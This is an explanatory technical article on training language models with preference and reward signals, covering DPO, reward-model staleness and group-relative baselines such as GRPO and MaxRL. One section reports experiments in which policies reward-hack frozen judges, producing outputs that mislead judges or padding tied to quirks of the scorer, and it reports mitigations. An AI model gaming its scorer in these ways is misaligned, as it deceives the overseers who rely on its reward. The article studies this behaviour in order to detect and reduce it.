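| Reinforcement learning with a scorer retrained on the policy's outputs | Fresh | Fresh | Updated |

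Reinforcement learning with a frozen reward model counts as online because the policy keeps generating new responses. But the reward model was trained on labels collected earlier, so it has to predict how a labeller would have judged the new responses. A prompted judge evaluates those responses directly, though its weights are usually frozen too.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from a known result about the KL penalty. The policy that maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model is

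$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two rewards. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy and the reference model:

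$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Reducing this loss moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The preferred response gets a positive weight and the rejected response gets a negative weight of the same size, much like the advantages in a group of two. Suppose a labeller preferred explanation A of photosynthesis to explanation D, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so $m = 0$ and the weights are 0.05 and −0.05. Once the policy makes A ten times as likely as the reference model does, and D a tenth as likely, $m$ is 0.46 and the weights have shrunk to 0.039 and −0.039.

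These formulas don't depend on who wrote the two responses, so developers can build the whole dataset in advance. This makes DPO simple, and it takes little compute. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. If A's log-probability drops by 2 and D's by 5, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55. The lost probability must go to other responses, which may have no labels. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* also notes that no theorem links a fall in the DPO loss to a rise in expected reward.

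#### The online version

Online AI feedback, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same loss to new pairs of responses. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes each step as sampling two responses from the current policy, having a prompted language model pick the better one, and updating the policy with the loss. Guo and colleagues used a language model because asking people at every step would cost too much.

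Online DPO is close to policy-gradient training on win rates. In a group of two, the winner has a win rate of 1 and the loser 0, so their advantages are $1/2$ and $-1/2$. On its first step, online DPO gives them weights of $\beta/2$ and $-\beta/2$, the same advantages multiplied by $\beta$. Later it gives less weight to pairs that the policy already separates well. The match holds only if the policy generated both responses, because a policy gradient is an average over the policy's own responses.

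Early results favoured the online version, which closed much, but not all, of the gap between DPO and PPO, according to Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) in *Humanline*. Even a little fresh labelling seemed to help. With one extra round of labelling during training, the method in *BPO* (2024) raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 72.0 to 80.2 per cent, and the win rate on a helpfulness dataset from 82.2 to 89.1 per cent. Some of that gain may come from the method's other change, which keeps the policy close to the model that wrote the responses.

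### How a reward model goes stale

A reward model is stale when the policy no longer writes the kind of response the reward model was fitted to. Suppose every explanation of photosynthesis in the training data is under 150 words, and labellers usually preferred the longer ones because they were more complete. The reward model may learn that longer is better. When the policy starts writing padded 600-word explanations, the reward model may still score them highly, because its training data contained no explanations that were too long.

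This error is a bias, so sampling more responses cannot remove it. Staleness is different from training on stale samples, which are responses from an older version of the policy.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) proposed direct-RLAIF, which replaces the reward model with a live judge. In the usual method of the time, a language model compared stored pairs of responses, and a reward model learned from those comparisons. Retraining the reward model on newer responses could keep it current, but was slow. In direct-RLAIF, a prompted language model rated each new response from 1 to 10. The reward was the expected score under the judge's token probabilities, rescaled to between −1 and 1. REINFORCE with a learned baseline then updated the policy.

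They tested both methods on summarising Reddit posts, with the smallest PaLM 2 model as both policy and judge. Human raters preferred the direct method's summaries to those of the supervised starting model 74 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the reward-model method. When raters compared the two methods' summaries with each other, they preferred the direct method's 60 per cent of the time. On helpful dialogue, where the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model, the direct method beat the starting model 66 per cent of the time.

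Lee and colleagues suggest two explanations. The direct method avoids staleness, and it also avoids whatever is lost when a reward model imitates a judge. Their experiment cannot separate the two. It also changed the judge's task from choosing the better of two summaries to rating a single summary. The result is good evidence that a live judge can work, but weaker evidence that staleness limited the reward model.

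The comparison also used judges of the same size, though developers with a limited budget might not. A language model that labels data for a reward model labels each stored pair only once and is then no longer needed, so developers can afford a better one. The largest PaLM 2 model's labels matched human preferences on summaries 78.0 per cent of the time, compared with 62.7 per cent for the smallest. Training against a reward model built from the largest model's labels gave a 71 per cent win rate over the starting model, so the small live judge roughly matched a much better labeller used through a reward model.

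#### More recent comparisons

In a larger comparison, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026, *Reasoning over mathematical objects*) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers a simple program cannot check. The scorer did not see the correct answers. Before training, the model averaged 35.2 per cent on five mathematics competitions. Training against the best of three frozen reward models, which had seven billion weights, raised the average only to 36.1, and training against one of the others lowered it to 29.8. Using a prompted copy of the 1.7-billion-weight policy as the judge raised the average to 38.8, and using a prompted 32-billion-weight model raised it to 41.9.

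The judges reasoned in writing before they gave a score, while the reward models produced a number directly, so the ability to work through a problem may explain more of the gap than staleness does. The results for ordinary chat also support this, since the live judge had little or no advantage outside mathematics. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to everyday instructions, training against the best reward model gave a length-adjusted win rate of 43.0 per cent. Training against a prompted judge gave 40.1 per cent when it scored responses singly and 43.9 per cent when it compared every pair.

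Labelling fresh responses can do harm if the labeller has not been updated to judge them well. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model, fine-tuned on stored preferences, labelled pairs of responses for a larger one. It reports consistently better results when the small model labelled stored pairs than when it labelled the larger model's fresh responses. The small model had learned from data that resembled the stored pairs but not the fresh responses.

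### Fresh responses with old labels

Training on fresh responses can help even when the judge was trained only on old labels. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using four public preference datasets covering summarisation, chat, helpfulness and harmlessness. They relabelled each dataset with an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters. For the offline runs, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online runs, they trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs, froze it, and used it to label the policy's fresh responses.

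The online and offline runs used the same loss, a relative of DPO, and drew on the same stored labels. Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. The online policies generally won more comparisons at the same divergence, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The team tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, which favoured offline training. Counting computing time would have favoured it further, but the comparison left that out.

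Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better only because it sees a wider variety of responses. They saved every pair from an online run and used the collection as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. In random order, most of the advantage disappeared on three of the four datasets, though on the chat dataset the shuffled run came close to online training. The order matters because the saved responses track the policy as it improves, and shuffling can present a response long before or after the policy would write it. A little shuffling did no harm, so the responses do not have to match the current policy exactly.

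Offline training on much better responses did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues generated a new dataset with policies that had finished online training and labelled it with the 11-billion-weight model. Training on this dataset improved the starting model only slightly. The starting model would rarely have written such responses, so learning which of two was better did little to improve its own.

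The offline policies were better at identifying the winning response, which is what their loss trains, but the online policies wrote better responses. When Tang and colleagues used the policies' log-ratios to predict which stored response had won, offline policies were right 60 to 70 per cent of the time and online policies a little under half the time. Under offline training, the probability of the winning responses also fell clearly over time, which the DPO loss permits, as the earlier example showed.

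The same experiments also measured staleness directly. As the online policy moved away from the stored data, the frozen preference model agreed less and less often with the 11-billion-parameter model. Training on fresh responses therefore worked better even though the preference model was going stale, but that model's growing errors probably contributed to the eventual decline in quality. The models in these experiments were small even for 2024, so the size of the effects may not carry over to current ones.

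### How fresh do the responses need to be?

More recent experiments with a larger model also support using fresh responses, but suggest that a training run need not generate them at every step. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, varying how often the model that writes responses received the latest weights. In the offline runs, the starting model wrote every response. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a frozen reward model scored chat responses, with the best and worst response to each prompt forming a DPO pair. The scorer was the same throughout, so the DPO runs differed mainly in the age of their responses.

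| Training method | Mathematics (Math500), % correct | Chat (AlpacaEval), length-adjusted win rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 updates | 58.9 | Not reported |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 |

Offline training gave less than half the available gain in chat and a little over half in mathematics. Refreshing the weights every 10 updates recovered nearly all of the rest. Refreshing them every 100 updates worked just as well in mathematics but made chat training too unstable. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, so 32 updates covered the whole dataset. Tang and colleagues had also found, using partly shuffled data, that training tolerates slightly old responses.

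Training on fresh responses made the policy better at earning the frozen model's reward, including in ways that the designers did not want. The reward model gave long responses higher scores, and the policies in the online chat runs wrote longer and longer ones. The researchers limited this by choosing the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted score. Online training on chat alone also cut accuracy on Math500 from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent.

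#### The case that freshness is incidental

*Humanline* makes the strongest case for stored responses. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh draw on prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities, to argue that what matters is whether the training data match people's impression of what a model can do, wherever the data came from. They propose two changes to DPO, GRPO and similar methods. The first replaces the reference model every few steps with the policy from one step earlier. The second limits each token's probability ratio between the policy and the reference model to between about 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss.

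The experiments compared training Llama3-8B-Instruct on stored responses from other models (offline) with training it on fresh responses scored by the same reward model (online). Without the two changes, online training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training. With them, offline training matched online training, and most of the improvement came from updating the reference model. The changes doubled the running time of offline GRPO, but it was still over six times as fast as online GRPO.

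In a mathematics experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO did clearly worse when it generated responses only once every 64 steps. With the two changes, GRPO on the same schedule reached 59.3 per cent on the MATH500 test, the same as ordinary GRPO with fresh responses at every step. The modified run still trained on the policy's own older responses, so it is closer to semi-online training than to training on a fixed dataset.

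In the chat experiments, stored responses worked well only if the starting model already gave them a fairly high probability. The least likely quarter, in which the starting model gave each token an average probability of roughly 0.36 to 0.70, produced significantly worse results than the rest. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that offline training improves when the data come from something close to the starting policy. The practical claim that careful updates can replace much of the sampling of new responses is well supported. The results do not depend on the theory about human perception, which the paper describes as an untested extension from money to text.

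### Exploiting a frozen judge

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score without improving its responses. Researchers usually detect it by tracking a second measure that the policy is not trained on. If the training reward keeps rising while the second measure falls, the policy is probably exploiting the scorer.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used this method to study language-model judges. Their reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that reasons before it answers, scored stored responses on a scale from 0 to 9. The team used about 164,000 of these scored responses to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. Reasoning judges also learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then had a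 round of reinforcement learning that mostly taught them to follow the required format.

Each judge was then frozen and used to train three policies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Training used GRPO with groups of eight responses, advantages computed from the judge's expected scores, and no KL penalty, for up to 1,200 steps. The training judge and the reference judge both periodically scored the policy's responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

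When trained against the non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually reached the maximum training reward of 9, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. Once all eight responses score almost 9, GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies trivial differences between them.

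Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, by contrast, improved their reference scores slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly reached high levels. They earned these high scores with outputs that mislead judges, including a judge that had no part in the training. The rising reference score was therefore also a sign of reward hacking, although the scores alone would have made the training look successful.

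A judge's performance on stored responses did not predict the outcome of training. The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference judge, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement on stored responses | Policy's reference score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
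| 8B, reasoning, without imitation of the reference judge | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

Staleness can explain part of this. The researchers trained the smaller judges on responses from other models, so the policies' responses were unfamiliar from the start and became more so. But the reference judge was never fitted to those stored responses, and the policies' outputs misled it too, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times. A judge can therefore fail because of its own weakness even when its verdicts are current. The policies found that weakness by training against smaller models trained to imitate the reference judge, so the experiment does not show how quickly they would have found it by training against the reference judge itself.

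#### What the judge costs

A reasoning judge can need at least as much computing power as the policy, because it writes its own reasoning about every response. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge. A full run took about 120 hours, so judging used roughly 3,840 processor-hours. Shorter reasoning would have used less computing power, but it made the judge worse. An 8-billion-weight judge that wrote about 980 tokens per verdict scored 89.3 for agreement with the reference judge, compared with 79.9 for one that wrote about 43. Policies trained with the brief judge also showed more severe reward hacking.

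On the same hardware, training with a judge that compared responses in pairs took about six times as long as training with a judge that scored each response once. Pairwise comparison did not prevent exploitation either. With the non-reasoning pairwise judge, the reference score fell as before, and with the reasoning one, the high scores again came from misleading outputs.

### Keeping the scorer current

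One way to reduce staleness is to train the judge on the policy's own responses. Aggarwal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per problem from the Qwen3-1.7B policy, had gpt-oss-120b mark each one correct or incorrect, and trained a 32-billion-weight judge on a balanced set of about 19,000 examples. For comparison, they trained the same judge on responses from a weaker Llama model and from the stronger Qwen3-8B. The policy's average on the five mathematics competitions depended on which judge it trained against:

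| Judge | Policy's average, % |
|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own responses | 43.4 |
| Prompted, with no extra training | 41.9 |
| Trained on the Llama model's responses | 41.1 |
| Trained on Qwen3-8B's responses | 40.4 |

All three trained judges became more accurate on the kind of response they trained on, but only the one trained on the policy's own responses beat the prompted judge. The differences were small and inconsistent across the five competitions, and the prompted judge led by 3.5 points on one of them. Judge size also mattered, since training a 1.7-billion-weight judge on its own responses produced a slightly worse policy than prompting it. The judge is also current only at the start, because its weights stay frozen while the policy trains.

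Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, changed the scorer during the run. They kept a frozen reward model as the main source of reward and added a growing list of penalties:

$$R_t = R_0 - 0.5\,n_t$$

Here $R_0$ is the reward model's score for a response, and $n_t$ is the number of penalties on the list at step $t$ that the response triggers. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 recent responses, with their scores and the signs of their advantages, and looked for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. It could add one penalty to the list at a time. A smaller judge then checked every new response against the list, and the software dropped penalties that no longer applied. The large model ran in the background, so training did not wait for it.

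They trained a 35-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on two tasks, clinical counselling and creative writing, and used separate benchmarks to measure quality:

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

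With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. In counselling, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. By the end of the creative writing run, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The penalties slowed the decline in quality and raised its peak, even though the reward model's scores ended up lower.

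Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs from the exploits they had found in counselling, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the model. Its accuracy on test pairs hardly changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent. When they trained a new policy against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new. A single round of retraining removed known weaknesses but did not make the reward model safe to optimise for long. They did not test repeated retraining during a run.

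Changing the scorer also changes the advantages. A penalty affects the update only when some responses in a group trigger it and others do not. If 12 of 16 responses open with "Okay" and each is penalized 0.5, the average reward falls by 0.375. Those 12 responses each lose 0.125 of advantage, and the other four each gain 0.375. If all 16 open with "Okay", the baseline cancels the penalty. The method therefore has to respond after a habit appears but before it spreads to every response in the group.

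## What happens when the baseline is the average of other responses?

Methods that compute the baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt, as in the "Okay" example, don't need a critic. Most current training of language models on checkable answers uses one of these methods. Their formulas look nearly alike, but while some of the differences only rescale the update, others change what the training maximises.

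### Four formulas

Let $R_1, \dots, R_G$ be the rewards of the $G$ responses in a group and $\bar R$ their mean. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares each response with the average of the others:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - b_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts the mean of the whole group, including the response itself, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

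$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j (R_j - \bar R)^2}$$

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", drops the divisor and keeps only $R_i - \bar R$. It comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which also changed how the loss treats long responses.

The last method, from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, takes its statistics from the whole training batch. In its original form it can use a single response per prompt. A variant for several responses subtracts the group mean first and then divides by the standard deviation of all the centred rewards in the batch:

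$$A_i^{\text{R++}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}, \qquad A_i^{\text{R++ baseline}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}$$

### The response's own reward

The group mean contains the reward of the response under evaluation, which seems to break the rule that a baseline must not leak information about that response. RLOO clearly obeys the rule, because the policy samples the other responses independently. The group mean turns out to be harmless too, and Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a proof in two lines. The rewards of the group add up to $R_i + (G-1)\,b_i$, so

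$$\bar R = \frac{R_i + (G-1)\,b_i}{G}$$

$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{G\,R_i - R_i - (G-1)\,b_i}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

Including a response's own reward in the mean shrinks its advantage, compared with averaging only the other responses, by the same factor for every response to every prompt. With groups of eight, the factor is 7/8, and a learning rate 8/7 times as large offsets this. Han and Hu therefore call Dr. GRPO "practically equivalent" to RLOO. With a group of one, the factor is zero, so the policy learns nothing.

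The earlier two-response example, with rewards of 10 and 11 and a true gradient of 0.25, shows the effect of this factor in groups of two. Half the time, both samples are the same response and every advantage is zero with either baseline. When the samples differ, RLOO gives an estimate of 0.5, so its average is 0.25, equal to the true gradient. Subtracting the group mean gives 0.25 when the samples differ, so its average is 0.125, half the true gradient.

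There is another way to write the RLOO gradient that makes its behaviour easier to see. If $s_i$ stands for $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, then

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (R_i - b_i)\,s_i = \frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j} (R_i - R_j)(s_i - s_j)$$

Each pair of responses contributes the difference in their rewards times the difference in their gradients, so pairs with equal rewards contribute nothing. Statisticians call this kind of average over all pairs a U-statistic, and *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses GRPO's gradient as one.

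### One correct answer, or four

Suppose a program scores each of eight answers to a math problem as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The table shows the advantages when one of the eight is correct and when four are. The last row is calculated for a batch of just these two groups.

| Method | One correct: right answer | One correct: each wrong answer | Four correct: each right answer | Four correct: each wrong answer |
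|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1 | −0.143 | 0.571 | −0.571 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.875 | −0.125 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| GRPO | 2.65 | −0.38 | 1 | −1 |
| REINFORCE++ with group baseline | 2.06 | −0.29 | 1.18 | −1.18 |

The first two rows and the last differ only by a constant factor, since the last divides both groups by the same number. GRPO divides the first group by 0.33 and the second by 0.5, so it gives the lone success relatively more weight. A lone success among $G$ responses gets a GRPO advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, while an evenly split group gives 1 and −1 whatever its size. (Some software computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ instead of $G$, which would give 2.47 and −0.35 for the first group.)

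Plain REINFORCE++ has no per-prompt baseline. With these 16 responses as its batch, it would give every right answer an advantage of 1.48 and every wrong one −0.67, whichever problem they answered. The expected gradient is still correct up to scale if the batch is large, because the batch mean is then nearly constant. But when the policy almost always solves a problem, nearly every response to it gets an advantage of 1.48, which adds noise that a per-prompt baseline would remove.

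Hu and colleagues argue that the extra noise is worth accepting, because comparing many responses to one prompt encourages the policy to memorise that prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only 30 competition problems. GRPO scored 95 per cent on those problems but solved none of the next year's problems in a single attempt. REINFORCE++ scored 71 per cent on the training problems and 2.5 per cent on the new ones, or 40 per cent when one correct answer in 16 attempts was enough. GRPO's responses had shrunk to about 30 tokens, a sign that the model was reciting memorised answers.

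Training on thirty problems is far from normal practice, though, and the two methods also penalised divergence from the reference model differently. With 20,000 varied prompts and a reward model trained on preferences, the gap nearly vanished. On a chat benchmark, REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 and GRPO 46.8, while RLOO scored 44.6 and REINFORCE++ with the group baseline 44.2. REINFORCE++ still led GRPO by about two points on mathematics and coding tests that its training had not targeted.

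### The divisor as a choice of objective

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can keep the updates a similar size. But the standard deviation depends on the reward of each response in the group, so the proof that baselines leave the expected gradient unchanged no longer applies. *Cord* (2026), a paper on language models that fill in masked text, leaves out the divisor for this reason. For binary rewards, we can work out the division's effect exactly.

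Let $p$ be the policy's chance of solving a given problem. The expected reward on that problem is $p$, and RLOO's average update follows $\nabla p$. In a very large group, the mean reward is almost exactly $p$ and the standard deviation almost exactly $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by either one multiplies the whole update for that problem by a fixed number, and the chain rule gives the function that the policy is then climbing:

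$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}, \qquad\quad \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \nabla \log p$$

GRPO with large groups maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over the prompts, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, while RLOO and Dr. GRPO maximise the average of $p$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proposes dividing by the group's mean reward, which moves the objective towards the average of $\log p$. It calls the method MaxRL because ordinary supervised training maximises $\log p$ when it raises the likelihood of correct answers. In a group of eight with one correct answer, MaxRL gives the correct answer an advantage of 7 and each wrong answer −1. In an evenly split group, the advantages are 1 and −1.

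The three objectives put different prices on the same improvement. Here is how much each one rises when the chance of solving a problem goes up by one percentage point:

| Divisor | Objective | From 1% to 2% | From 50% to 51% | From 98% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $p$ | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Standard deviation | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 0.083 | 0.020 | 0.083 |
| Mean | $\log p$ | 0.693 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

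The size of each problem's expected update also depends on how much $p$ changes with the policy's parameters. In the one-logit policy, $\nabla p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is small near 0 and 1. Without a divisor, the expected update is 0.09 for a problem the policy solves 10 per cent of the time, 0.25 at 50 per cent and 0.09 at 90 per cent, so training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. Dividing by the standard deviation changes these figures to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. Medium problems still get the largest updates, but hard and easy problems each get a larger share of the total than before. Dividing by the mean gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so the hardest problems get the largest updates.

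*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls the effect of dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO a "question-level difficulty bias". Bay and Yearick measured this effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. The division raised very hard and very easy problems' share of the gradient from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent.

#### Small groups

The large-group limits are only approximate for the small groups used in practice. Bay and Yearick calculate that at $G = 8$, GRPO's gradient is 93 per cent of its large-group value on a problem the policy solves half the time, but only 54 per cent on one it solves 5 per cent of the time.

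For MaxRL, Tajwar and colleagues work out the objective exactly. The logarithm has the expansion

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

in which $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, and MaxRL with groups of $G$ keeps the first $G-1$. On a problem with a 1 per cent chance of success, the full logarithm would multiply the update by 100. Groups of eight multiply it by 6.8 and groups of 128 by 72. Larger groups usually just reduce noise, but for MaxRL they also change the goal.

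#### Which divisor works better?

The choice between MaxRL and GRPO depends on whether the aim is to succeed on one attempt or on at least one of many. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct is called pass@k, and a model scores higher on it by solving hard problems even occasionally. Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using groups of 16 responses per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, it also improved pass@k over both GRPO and the model before training. MaxRL needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer attempts to reach the same pass@k as the GRPO-trained model, assuming a perfect checker to pick out the correct one.

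MaxRL can learn more slowly at first. In an experiment with a 360-million-parameter model and a fixed set of school mathematics problems, RLOO and GRPO peaked after about ten passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about thirty.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in software engineering with a 35-billion-parameter model, though its authors doubt that the hardest problems deserve the most weight. They measured how quickly the share of unsolved tasks falls as the model makes more attempts. For the starting model, ten times as many attempts cut that share by about 59 per cent. After Dr. GRPO training, the cut was only 54 per cent, because training had mostly made fairly easy tasks easier. After MaxRL training, it was 57 per cent, roughly the original rate.

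On coding problems, however, the best pass@100 came from weightings that give the most weight to problems with success rates between 25 and 40 per cent. Decugis and colleagues note that the signal from very hard problems depends on very few successes. By the formulas, a single success in a group of 128 responses has an advantage of 127 under MaxRL, about 11 under GRPO and about 1 under Dr. GRPO.

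### Overconfident forecasts

On any single problem with a definite answer, the best policy under all three objectives is to be right every time. For such problems, the divisor only affects how training trades off performance on one problem against another. When the reward depends on chance, the divisor can also change which policy is best.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to forecast events. The model outputs a probability $\hat p$ that an event will happen, and its reward is $\log \hat p$ if the event happens and $\log(1-\hat p)$ if it does not. This reward is highest on average when the forecast equals the true probability. In a synthetic test with 20 kinds of question, RLOO, PPO and GRPO without its divisor all learned forecasts close to the true probabilities. Standard GRPO learned to forecast 1 per cent when the true probability was below one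 half and 99 per cent when it was above.

To see why, suppose a group has two responses, which forecast 0.8 and 0.9 for an event whose true probability is 0.8. The same outcome determines both rewards.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 0.8 | Reward for 0.9 | Centred advantage of 0.9 | GRPO advantage of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It happens | 80% | −0.22 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 1 |
| It does not | 20% | −1.61 | −2.30 | −0.35 | −1 |
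| Average | | −0.50 | −0.54 | −0.02 | 0.6 |

The bolder forecast gains a little when it is right and loses a lot when it is wrong, and on average it loses. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss the same size, so only their frequency matters, and the bolder forecast wins four times out of five. By the same arithmetic, 0.99 would beat 0.9, so the forecasts keep getting more extreme.

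Bereket and Leskovec found the same thing when they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real gene-editing experiments, using groups of four responses. Calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, was 0.29 with GRPO and 0.04 with each of the other methods. Accuracy was 67 or 68 per cent with every method and did not reveal the problem, because it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below one half.

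Removing only the divisor eliminated the overconfidence, which is unusually clear evidence that the divisor caused it. The study covers the case where one random outcome scores the whole group. When a judge scores each response separately, randomness in its verdicts has different effects because it can give equally good responses in a group different scores.

### Averaging over response length

GRPO as first published contains a second division, in the loss. It averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, so every token of response $i$ gets a weight of $A_i/|y_i|$, where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens. The policy gradient calls for a sum over tokens, so the average multiplies each response's contribution by $1/|y_i|$. On average, the update is then the one that would follow from a reward of

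$$\frac{R_i - \bar R}{|y_i|}$$

with the standard deviation left aside. Take a problem that the policy solves half the time. A correct answer of 500 tokens earns 0.001 on this scale and a correct answer of 1,000 tokens earns 0.0005, so brevity pays. A wrong answer costs 0.001 at 500 tokens but only 0.00025 at 2,000, so when the policy is going to be wrong, it does better to be wrong at length.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that this partly explains why responses kept getting longer during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. Many readers had seen the growth as a sign of deeper thought. Dr. GRPO instead divides by the same constant for every response, such as the maximum permitted length. The paper found the same averaging in several popular open-source versions of PPO, so the problem is not limited to group baselines.

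Other experiments support the mechanism. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained with a simpler supervised method that used the same length weighting wrote longer outputs when it trained on both correct and incorrect responses than when it trained on correct ones alone. However, length bias does not explain everything. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training only on correct responses with training only on incorrect ones, then repeated the comparison with Dr. GRPO's loss to check whether length caused the difference, and found the same trends.

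Dividing by length keeps longer responses, which have noisier gradients, from dominating the update. Developers who remove the division get an unbiased gradient but have to deal with the noise in some other way.

### Groups with nothing to compare

When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every group-relative advantage is zero. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and samples its responses independently, all $G$ are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a zero-variance group is therefore

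$$P_0 = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For $p = 0.1$ and $G = 8$, the probability that the responses are all correct or all incorrect is $0.1^8 + 0.9^8$, or 0.43, nearly all of it from groups with no correct answer. With the same group size, the probability is less than 0.01 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.92 at $p = 0.01$. Increasing the group size to 16 would lower the probability at $p = 0.1$ to 0.19.

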